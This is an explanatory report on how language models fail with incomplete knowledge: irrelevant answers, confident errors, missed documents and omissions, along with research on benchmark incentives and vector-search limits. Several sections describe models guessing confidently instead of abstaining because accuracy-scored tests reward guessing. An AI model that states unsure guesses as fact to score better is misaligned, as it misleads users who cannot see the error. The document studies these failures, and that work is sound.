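# How language models fail when their knowledge is incomplete: irrelevant answers, confident errors and missed documents

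## Three failures and what a reader can see of them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people use it in ordinary language to look things up, condense long documents and draft new ones. In any of these tasks there can be a knowledge gap, which is information that the task needs but that neither the model's training nor the text it is given reliably supplies. A fact may be too rare, too recent or too private for the model to have learned it in training, and a search may fail to find it.

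A gap in a system's knowledge need not cause harm, because the system can decline to answer or report that it found nothing. Researchers call this abstention. If the system answers anyway, the answer may have little to do with the request, may be false but show no sign of doubt, or may leave out a document that would have changed it. The harm to the reader depends largely on how hard the failure is to notice.

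### Where the information comes from

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the training text well. The model cannot look up a given page in its parameters, which tend to hold facts that many texts repeat and to hold rare ones poorly. In *OpenAI API*, Downes (2023), an education technologist who reviews such material on his website, quoted a warning from OpenAI's advice to developers that GPT models "can confidently invent fake answers, especially when asked about esoteric topics".

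Training also stops at some date. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, responses do not cover events after this cutoff without tools such as web search. A company's contracts or a patient's file will normally not have been in the training text.

The second source is the prompt, which is everything the system gives the model to respond to, including the question, the earlier conversation and any document the user has pasted in. It is missing whatever the user did not think to include.

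The third gap comes from search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks for documents that match the question, ranks them, and passes the best few to the model, which writes an answer from them. Search can fill both earlier gaps, since it can reach yesterday's news or a private archive, but it can also miss documents. A file may be missing from the index, the catalogue that the software searches, because nobody uploaded it. On the open web, according to OpenAI's help page, access can be blocked by a paywall or by a site's robots.txt file, in which the owner sets out what automated visitors may read. A document can also be in the index but rank too low to reach the model. Many systems show the model only titles and short extracts at first, so it may pass over a page whose relevant paragraph lies outside the extract.

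A better search engine does not help much when there is little worth finding. Nieman Journalism Lab's *People are using Facebook and Instagram as search engines* (2020) describes "data voids", a term from Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd for topics that many people want information about but few credible sources cover.

The finished answer usually blends these sources into uniform prose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how people's dealings with AI systems break down, uses the category of unclear provenance for cases where users cannot tell what a system generated, what it retrieved, or whether any human checked it. A reader in that position does not know which of the gaps above to worry about.

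### One question, three ways to fail

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant how many days' notice the company must give to end its contract with a cleaning firm. The right answer is ninety.

The assistant might reply with four tidy paragraphs on what notice periods are for and how they vary between industries. This is irrelevant output, text that does not answer the request. It is harder to notice when the assistant fluently answers a related question. For example, the assistant might explain, correctly and with the clause number, how much notice the cleaning firm must give before it raises its prices.

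Or the assistant might reply "thirty days". Thirty is a common figure in contracts of this kind, and the reply contains no "probably" and no suggestion to check. A false statement without any sign of doubt is a confident inaccuracy. It is one form of what people widely call hallucination, a looser word that OpenAI's help page applies to wrong dates and definitions as well as invented quotations and studies. The problem is old for the field. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for that model, listed "convincing text that is subtly false" among its limitations.

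The way developers train and score a model helps explain why it so often guesses when it lacks knowledge and could abstain. Researchers often look to calibration, a match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right, as a remedy. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence and about ninety are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. About one in a hundred of the answers it gives with 99% confidence will be wrong, and the reader of that answer has no way to tell.

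The third case is less obvious. The parties amended the contract twice, first to sixty days and later to ninety. The search finds only the first amendment, so the assistant answers "sixty days", with a working link to a clause that does give that figure. This is a retrieval miss, in which a relevant document exists but the search does not return it.

The employee has also received a confident inaccuracy, though one with an unusual cause. Microsoft's *Transparency note* defines "ungrounded content" as output that is "nonfactual or inaccurate from what was present in the source materials". This definition combines being false with misrepresenting the sources, but only the first applies here. "Sixty days" is wrong about the contract, but it matches the source material that the model received. A developer who tests only whether answers agree with the retrieved documents will miss the error.

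An omission is similar to a retrieval miss, but it happens when the system writes a summary, list or answer and leaves out something that belongs there. If the search had returned both amendments and the assistant had mentioned only the first, the employee would have been just as badly off, but an engineer would have to look for the fault somewhere other than the search.

### What it takes to find out

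A failure is visible if the reader can recognise it from the output alone. Otherwise it is invisible, and the reader has to check the source or repeat the search to find it.

The employee can see that the four paragraphs on notice periods in general don't answer her question, because she asked for a number and did not get one. She can rephrase the question in a minute.

"Thirty days" is invisible by this definition, since the false sentence reads exactly as a true one would. But it is a specific claim, and she can check it against the notice clause in the contract. The work of checking depends on how many claims the answer makes and how easily she can reach a source for each. A long report with sixty figures may be more than anyone will check, though every false claim in it is still on the page and can be looked up.

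The missed amendment leaves her no such starting point. If she checks the one claim against its link, she will find that it is correct. To discover the miss, she would have to search again in other words, read through the contract folder, or ask a colleague who remembers the negotiation, and the answer gives her no reason to do any of these. A reader who follows every link may even be more confident in the answer than one who doesn't check carefully.

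Abstention helps only partly. If the assistant replies that it found no notice clause, the employee knows that the answer is missing but cannot tell whether the contract has no such clause or the search failed to find it.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that a human review outputs before anyone uses them, especially where the stakes are high, and that the reviewer have the information needed to verify them. For example, someone reviewing summaries of notes should have easy access to the original notes. This is enough for a summary, because the notes are finite and contain anything the summary left out. The same rule is much harder to follow for search. The reviewer cannot tell from the returned documents what the search missed, so they would need access to the whole collection and the time to read it.

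As a safety measure, the same OpenAI guidance suggests that developers send customers to the best-matching existing support article where they can, instead of having the model write an answer from scratch. This can also make mistakes easier to notice. If the match is poor, the customer can usually see that the article is about the wrong product, whereas an answer written from scratch can be about the right product and still contain errors the customer doesn't notice.

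### The same error, different readers

Whether a failure is visible depends on the reader as well as the text. A pharmacist may immediately notice that a dose is ten times too high, while a patient may not. An experienced lawyer may even notice a retrieval miss, such as a memo that leaves out the leading case, because she already knows the case exists. But people mostly ask about what they do not know, so the reader best able to catch an error is often the one who least needs the answer.

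A novice also cannot safely judge a system by first testing it on a familiar subject, because good answers about cooking are little evidence of good answers about tax law. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, from the GPT-3 period, invited researchers to study why generative models have "surprisingly strong and surprisingly weak areas of capability", and whether anyone could predict which areas would be strong or weak.

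Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to label 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude labeled 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user did, and 9% were mixed. Two of the failures described above were among the most common patterns. In what they call the "silent mismatch", the model pursues a different goal from the user's, plausibly enough that neither the model nor the user remarks on it. In the "confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

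In the 79% figure, "invisible" means that the user did not react. A user who spots an error can close the window without comment, and the most common pattern in the study, the "walkaway", is an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain about the reply. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Neither figure measures the proportion of failures that readers could not have recognised.

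Those conversations came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which have long been superseded, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The finding about invisibility is weaker evidence than it looks, because no users saw the new responses, so none could object to them.

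Claude Opus 4.6 and a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of the failure labels in a sample of 10,000, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Potts and Sudhof also had a catch-all category for failures that came with no signal. Only ten conversations landed in it, and they read this as a sign that their scheme has few blind spots. That inference seems too quick, because the labelling model worked from signals in the conversation, and a document that a search failed to return would leave none. Such a conversation would most likely count as a success. None of the eight categories corresponds to a retrieval miss.

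Potts and Sudhof offer some support for the idea that experts see more failures. They found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which they attribute to the field's many experts, who can spot mistakes and are inclined to object to them. They also note that software is easy to verify. Even a beginner can see when code does not run, so the result cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of easy verification.

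### Ten documents

The two standard measures of a search show why its misses are so hard to see. Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search returned:

precision = (relevant items returned) / (all items returned)

recall = (relevant items returned) / (all relevant items in the collection)

Suppose the company's folder on the cleaning firm holds ten documents, four of which bear on the notice period: the original contract, its two amendments, and a letter from the firm confirming the ninety days. The search returns the original contract, the first amendment and a cleaning rota. Two of the three are relevant, so precision is 2/3. The employee can work this out by opening the three documents, since the rota is obviously irrelevant.

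Recall is 2/4, or 1/2, but she cannot work that out because the denominator depends on the seven documents she has not seen. With the same results on her screen, recall would be 1 if none of those seven were relevant and 2/9, or about 22%, if all of them were.

Good precision therefore doesn't show that recall is good. A search that returned six documents, including all four relevant ones, would have the same precision of 2/3 but a recall of 1. A search that returned all ten documents in the folder would also have a recall of 1, but its precision would be only 4/10, and the employee would have to sort the documents herself. That is manageable with ten documents but impossible with ten million, so researchers who want to measure recall in large collections have to plant relevant documents in advance or estimate how many there are from samples.

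*The end of transparency?*, a chapter on workplace search, describes the risk that employees who don't find a relevant internal document will make a flawed decision, and that their careers will suffer for it. With older ranking formulas, a specialist could at least work out afterwards why a search had performed badly. The chapter argues that ranking with neural networks takes that transparency away.

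### Search, summarisation and generation

The same failures look different in different tasks. In the table, "generation" means writing new text, whether from the model's memory or from facts the user supplies.

| Failure | Search | Summarisation | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant output | Results share words with the query but concern another matter. Check: read them against the request. | The summary dwells on a side topic and passes over what the reader asked about. Check: read it against the request. | The text answers a neighbouring question or ignores the required format. Check: read it against the request. |
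| Confident inaccuracy | An answer credits a document with a claim that the document does not contain. Check: open the document and find the passage. | A name, number or conclusion differs from the source. Check: look up that point in the source. | The text contains an invented fact, quotation or reference. Check: look it up in an independent source. |
| Missing material | A relevant document never appears (a retrieval miss). Check: search again in other words or by another route, or read the collection. | A finding or caveat is absent (an omission). Check: reread the whole source. | A needed fact or exception is absent (an omission). Check: compare with the supplied facts or, if there were none, research the topic afresh. |

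The cases in the bottom row are the hardest to check, though the difficulty varies. Someone checking a summary can reread the source, but that takes the time the summary was meant to save. An essay written from memory is harder still, because there is no source to reread.

Models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation* (2024) tested this by asking models to turn short structured facts into sentences. One model, LLaMA, misread the instructions and missed the required format in nearly two-thirds of cases, a failure that anyone could see. When the prompt included a few worked examples, such off-target responses became rarer, but invented details, altered numbers and omitted facts made up a larger share of the failures. Without examples, the rate of inaccurate output was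 0.60 for LLaMA and 0.13 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the most reliable model in the comparison. Both models are now obsolete, and these rates are a poor guide to current ones. Still, the shift shows that a fix for visible failures can leave mostly errors that are harder for a reader to notice.

An experimenter who plants four relevant documents can tell when a search misses two of them. An auditor of a live product seldom knows how many relevant documents exist, and a conversation log records only the exchange between the user and the model. Because each method detects some of these failures and misses others, the evidence from each has to be considered separately.

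## Theory: why a model that does not know still answers

The assistant that answered "thirty days" could have replied that it did not know the notice period. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that a model would make false statements even if its training text contained no errors, so repeating mistakes from that text cannot fully explain such answers. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and grew out of a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI during the research, and the fourth is at Georgia Tech.

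Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model from a large body of text. Post-training then adjusts that model to follow instructions and, ideally, to stop making things up. Kalai and colleagues use statistics to explain why base models make false statements, and incentives to explain why post-training has not got rid of them.

### Writing is harder than judging

The statistical part compares writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Anyone who can reliably write valid text must in some sense be able to recognize it. So a model that is bad at telling valid texts from invalid ones should also be bad at producing only valid ones.

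A finite set of plausible texts is divided into the valid texts, V, and the errors, E. For hallucination, E contains every text with at least one falsehood. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which assigns errors zero probability. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to texts in E.

Now set the model an exam, which Kalai and colleagues call "is-it-valid" (IIV). Half of the items come from p and are therefore valid. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from E. Nobody has trained the model as a classifier, but it can serve as one: count a text as accepted if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as rejected otherwise. Let err_IIV be the share of the exam that the model gets wrong. Theorem 1 is then:

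err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that the model accepts, p̂(T) is the probability of T under the model, and p(T) is its probability under the training distribution.

The proof covers the two ways the model can fail the exam, which are accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. An accepted error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) on the exam, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_IIV. For the second case, suppose the model rejects texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the exam. If δ is zero, texts that the model rejects must also make up 30% of its own output. Valid texts can account for very little of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.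 The rest must be errors.

A question about one person's birthday illustrates the bound. Ignoring 29 February, E contains 364 wrong dates, and V contains the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that p always gives the right date, but the date was missing from the model's training data, so the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. The right date makes up half of the exam, so err_IIV is 1/2. The model accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or about 0.995, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

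A model that always responds "I don't know" fails half of the same exam and yet makes no errors. It puts all of its probability on a response that the training distribution never gives, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A negative bound rules out no error rate, so Theorem 1 constrains only models with a small δ.

Base models should have a small δ because pretraining usually minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, which is low when the model gives that text a high probability. Suppose the probability of every accepted text is multiplied by a common factor, and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the absolute value of the loss's slope with respect to that factor when the factor is 1. If δ is not zero, adjusting the factor slightly would lower the loss, which means that training stopped too early.

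They describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. δ depends only on how much probability the model gives to certain texts, not on any confidence stated in its answers. Even the clueless model above has a perfect δ of zero.

### Facts that appear once

A base model can easily avoid some errors by learning patterns. It rarely misspells common words, for example, because spelling follows regularities that recur throughout its training text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only if it appears in that text. Estimating how often the model will get such facts wrong therefore requires knowing how many of them are missing from its training text.

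Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collection contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two other people appear once each. To estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new, we count how many of the ten statements are about someone who doesn't appear in the other nine. Only the statements about the two people who appear once qualify, so the estimate is 2/10, or 20%.

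More generally, if item i turns up with probability p_i in each of N independent draws, the expected share of draws that are one-offs is the sum over all items of p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1). The expected probability that the next draw is new is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^N. These differ by at most 1/N, a bound that the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* takes from earlier work. When N is large, the share of one-offs is a very good estimate of the total probability of the items not yet seen, which statisticians call the missing mass.

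To connect missing mass with errors, Kalai and colleagues assume that facts are arbitrary. Each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of every other answer. The main step in the proof is to treat the answers to the unseen questions as if they were drawn after training. This does not change the model's output, which could not have depended on answers missing from its training data. The model can therefore do no better than a coin toss on the unseen half-and-half exam, so its expected err_IIV there is 1/2. The factor of 2 in the bound turns this into an error rate of about the whole missing mass.

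The result is Theorem 3. Let the singleton rate, sr, be the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Let |E_c| be the number of wrong answers to question c. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This figure is rounded and assumes a well-calibrated model and a very large training set. With sr = 0.2 and 364 wrong dates, the second term is only 0.0055, but the third shrinks slowly as N grows. With a million training examples, the third term is 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate is under 8%. With a billion, the term is 0.005 and the minimum rises to about 19%.

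The 20% is also a share of statements, not of people. In the collection of ten statements, two of the four people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20% because the other eight statements are about Einstein and Curie. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people will get many more false answers.

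The bound cannot be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner whose error rate roughly matches it. The learner memorises every answer in its training data and picks at random for everything else. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most about 20%.

The same learner shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not help much. Suppose the writers of that text answer a certain kind of question with "I don't know" 10% of the time. On questions of that kind whose answers it has not seen, the learner also says "I don't know" 10% of the time and guesses the other 90%. It has copied how often the writers lacked an answer, and that rate does not indicate which answers the learner itself lacks.

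Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborate the link between errors, once-seen facts and calibration. Models also rarely get country capitals wrong, which fits the theory because capitals appear constantly in training text. References to books and articles fit less well. Authors, publishers and universities all repeat them, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theory gives only a lower bound, so models can make more errors than it predicts, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. They make a similar point about counting letters, which is hard for a model that receives text in multi-letter fragments.

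That reply is correct, but it limits what the theory can predict. A high singleton rate implies many errors in a base model, but a low rate is compatible with any number of errors. Most facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. A dissertation title, for example, depends on its author's field and decade, so a model can sometimes narrow it down without having seen it. The proof does not cover such cases.

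### Any guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training reduces false statements, often by a lot. Kalai and colleagues think it would reduce them further if developers did not compare models on tests that reward guessing.

Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a 0.3 chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a blind guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, earns more on average than abstaining. Observation 1 in the paper generalizes this result. If abstaining always scores 0 and every other response scores 0 or 1, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

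Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields), and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. It may still favor an answer with errors over an abstention, because a reply that does not help the user can score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors can score 5 or 6.

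Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not solve the problem. A model that got every question wrong and gave its confidence as 0% each time would have a calibration error of zero.

A new test for hallucination will therefore not change much by itself, because a model that does well on it by abstaining may fall behind on most other tests. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini on one set of factual questions, although o4-mini gave far more wrong answers.

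### Stating the penalty

The classic remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L, which is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t should therefore set L = t/(1 − t).

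With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) For the model with a 0.3 chance of being right, the expected score of a guess is now 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it would do better to abstain, which scores 0 at any penalty. The table gives the expected score of a guess at the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use in their experiment.

| Chance of being right | L = 0 (t = 0) | L = 1 (t = 0.5) | L = 3 (t = 0.75) | L = 9 (t = 0.9) |
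|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties of this kind are decades old. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that popular benchmarks should adopt open rubrics so that developers cannot ignore them. The instruction can also offer a reward instead of a penalty. Telling the model that abstaining earns 75% credit creates the same incentive as telling it that each error loses 3 points.

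The reason to state the penalty for a wrong answer is that no single penalty suits every question. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about how many people an elevator can carry may do a lot. If the examiner keeps the penalty secret, a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a bold one under others, though neither developer has done anything wrong. If the question states the penalty, the same model can do best under all of them by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration in their preprint. An auditor can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model how confident it is.

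In their experiment, a model abstained when two of its answers disagreed. This lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions but raised its score under open rubrics, which supports the claim about incentives.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. An employee who asks about a notice period does not add that a wrong answer will lose three points. A model could become very good at following stated penalties and still guess when the prompt states none, so somebody would still have to decide how cautious it should be by default.

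### Does post-training have to keep the errors?

Theorem 1 does not show that a model must make errors after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues never claim that it does. The theorem applies only to models with a small calibration error δ, and post-training can make δ large. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. A model that has learned to abstain on birthdays it doesn't know no longer imitates its training text, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that well-aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". However, the confidence that such a model states can still be well calibrated.

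The theorems explain where the errors come from, and the scoring argument is meant to explain why finished products still make them. Observation 1 describes what a test-taker should do to maximise its score. Applying it to products requires the further assumption that developers train and select models largely by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues assert this, and it is plausible, but their survey of benchmarks shows only what the tests reward. Their own example suggests otherwise, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it abstained on most of the questions in that comparison and came second on accuracy. A company can also penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever public leaderboards reward.

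A rival explanation is that models guess because they cannot detect gaps in their knowledge. If so, a better scoring rule would reward abstaining but would not enable models to recognize when they should abstain.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that at least one older model, GPT-4o, has some of this ability. The probabilities that the model gave to its answers were much too extreme, so the study rescaled them using a separate set of questions. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right answer had the higher rescaled confidence about 90% of the time. GPT-4o also abstained less as this confidence rose, even without any instruction about a threshold, and was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 77%.

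*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models change their threshold for answering when the prompt states the stakes. In a setup close to an open rubric, models were told the penalty for a wrong answer and could abstain, but they mostly kept answering. As the penalty rose, their average scores dropped well below zero, especially on hard benchmarks such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and they fell further short of the best available policy. Adding a sentence that told them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made little difference. The paper concludes that the gap between confidence and action is "a deep behavioral prior" that simple prompt changes cannot easily override.

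Kalai and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect in their own experiment. Four more recent models abstained more often in nearly every case as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to keep their scores above zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The three sets of results are compatible if models have a default level of caution that a stated penalty changes only slightly.

This suggests that adding a penalty to the prompt is unlikely to fix the problem today. It is a weaker objection to using open rubrics as a benchmark, because developers can try to improve models that currently fail it. Developers could settle the matter by training a model on open-rubric scores and then checking whether its abstentions follow the stated penalty on new kinds of question.

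### Are false answers inevitable?

Several researchers have argued that no amount of training will eliminate hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli called it "an innate limitation" of language models in the title of a 2024 paper. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) defends a similar claim for models that may face situations their training did not cover.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues answer that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it responds "I don't know" to anything the database and calculator can't handle. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, also argues that the errors are not inevitable, because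 a model can abstain.

This shows that hallucination is not inevitable, but it is less reassuring about chatbots, because a system that knows a fixed list of facts and declines everything else would have little value. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input. The important property is therefore coverage, meaning how large a class of questions a system can answer correctly while never giving a false answer.

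Turing proved that no program can decide, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. Any system that must always answer this question "yes" or "no" will therefore be wrong about some programs. A system that may also reply "undetermined" can avoid errors by saying "yes" only when it has run the program and seen it stop, "no" only when it has found a proof that the program runs forever, and "undetermined" otherwise. But it will have to abstain on some programs, however it is designed.

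The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest, because the impossibility results concern systems that have to answer, while the reply concerns systems that may decline. Other theorists have studied what a system loses by declining. The preprint cites work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, who show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Suzuki and colleagues accept that hallucinations are inevitable but argue that developers can make them statistically negligible. These results don't predict how many false answers a buyer should expect from a system that still answers most questions, so that has to be measured.

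### What the theory leaves out

All of these results concern false assertions and largely exclude irrelevant answers. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it can't account for what the user meant but did not write.

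The theory explains even less about omissions. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. By that standard, a biography of two true sentences is valid, and so is a summary that leaves out the one important caveat. Penalties for false statements could even make omissions more common, because a model that is unsure of a detail can avoid the risk of a penalty by leaving it out. Kalai and colleagues list this among the proper ways to express uncertainty.

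Observation 1 applies to any system, including one that retrieves documents before it answers, so accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. But the assistant took the answer "sixty days" from a genuine document, so even a penalty of 9 points would not have made it abstain.

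## Theory: why a search misses documents, and how misses can be counted

The search behind the answer "sixty days" missed the second amendment to the cleaning contract. A modern search has several steps between the question and the prompt, and any of them could have dropped the amendment.

### From question to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, software builds the index. It extracts the text of each file, usually cuts long files into passages, and stores the passages in a form it can compare quickly. If the second amendment is a scanned page and the software extracted no text from it, no query will match it. Cutting can also make a passage harder to find. The amendment may read "Clause 14.2 is replaced by: ninety days", with the word "notice" in a different passage or only in the original contract.

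A search can also miss documents that use different words from the query. The employee asks about "ending" the contract, while lawyers write "termination". BM25, the standard keyword formula, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight, so a document that uses only synonyms will rank low. A search can also return irrelevant documents because they share words with the query. Takacs, Bracher and Vakulenko (2026), in *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval*, studied systems in which a language model finds documents by generating strings of text that occur in them. When asked who the last king of Scotland was based on, one of these systems returned only passages about Scottish monarchs. The question was about a fictional work, and the answer was Idi Amin, the former president of Uganda.

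Developers use vector search to find relevant documents even when their wording differs from the query's. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that an embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. The software computes the document vectors in advance and the query vector when the question arrives, then scores each document by how closely its vector aligns with the query vector.

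Every embedding model has a maximum input length and cuts off anything beyond it. A search can also miss a long text that fits if the text covers many subjects. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves that combining the vectors of varied sentences into one moves the result away from the individual sentences. If the amendment also deals with prices, insurance and keys, its vector may not be close to that of a question about any of them. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) states that recall falls most for outlier documents, which lie in parts of the space that queries rarely reach. In large collections the software also saves time by comparing the query with only the most promising groups of vectors, so it can miss a close match.

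Many systems then use a slower model, called a reranker, to reorder the top hundred or so results. The reranker reads the query together with each of these candidates. It can correct mistakes in the first ranking, but it cannot add a document that was not among the candidates.

The system keeps only the top k results. If 25 documents are relevant and k is 10, recall cannot exceed 10/25, or 40%, however good the ranking is. A larger k admits more irrelevant text, and the prompt has limited room. If the results don't fit, the software may shorten the passages or drop the last few, so even a document that ranked well can fail to reach the model. Takacs and colleagues include this problem in their list of failures.

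### One vector per document

Better engineering could reduce many of these losses. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argues that vector search also has a limit that training cannot remove, because a vector with a fixed number of dimensions (the numbers in the list) cannot support every combination of results.

Suppose each vector has only two dimensions and a length of one, so that all documents lie on a circle. Four documents, A, B, C and D, lie around it in that order. The query is another point on the circle, and the search returns the two nearest documents. These are always neighbours, so no query can return A with C, or B with D. With a third dimension, the four documents can be placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a query can return any pair. With five or more documents in three dimensions, there are again some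 pairs that no query can return.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but real collections are also much larger. Let n be the number of documents, k the number that a query should return, and d the number of dimensions. All vectors have a length of one. Weller and colleagues require that for every possible set of k documents some query scores each of them higher than all the other documents, by at least 2γ. Without such a gap, small errors in the vectors could change the results. Their theorem is:

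C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof compares the queries for two different sets. The first set contains a document i that the second lacks, and the second contains a document j that the first lacks. Document i must score at least 2γ higher than j for the first query and at least 2γ lower for the second, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Each set therefore needs its own query vector at least 2γ from all the others, and only a limited number of such vectors fit in d dimensions.

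Weller and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which they describe as roughly standard in practice. For a million documents, the theorem then requires at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every pair, 52 for every set of 10, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models have about 4,096.

Users will never ask for most of these combinations, but Weller and colleagues argue that the theorem still matters in practice because queries increasingly join unrelated things, as in "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". They also argue that existing tests cover too few combinations to reveal the problem. The example comes from QUEST, a test set with 3,357 queries and 325,000 documents, from which one could draw about 7 × 10^91 different sets of 20.

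### A simple test that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues built a test set called LIMIT to show the effect in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?" Exactly two documents answer each query. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

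The single-vector models in the test, which had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to reach 20% recall even when they returned 100 documents. In a smaller version with only the 46 answer documents, the best model's top two results contained less than 60% of the answers. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full test. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt.

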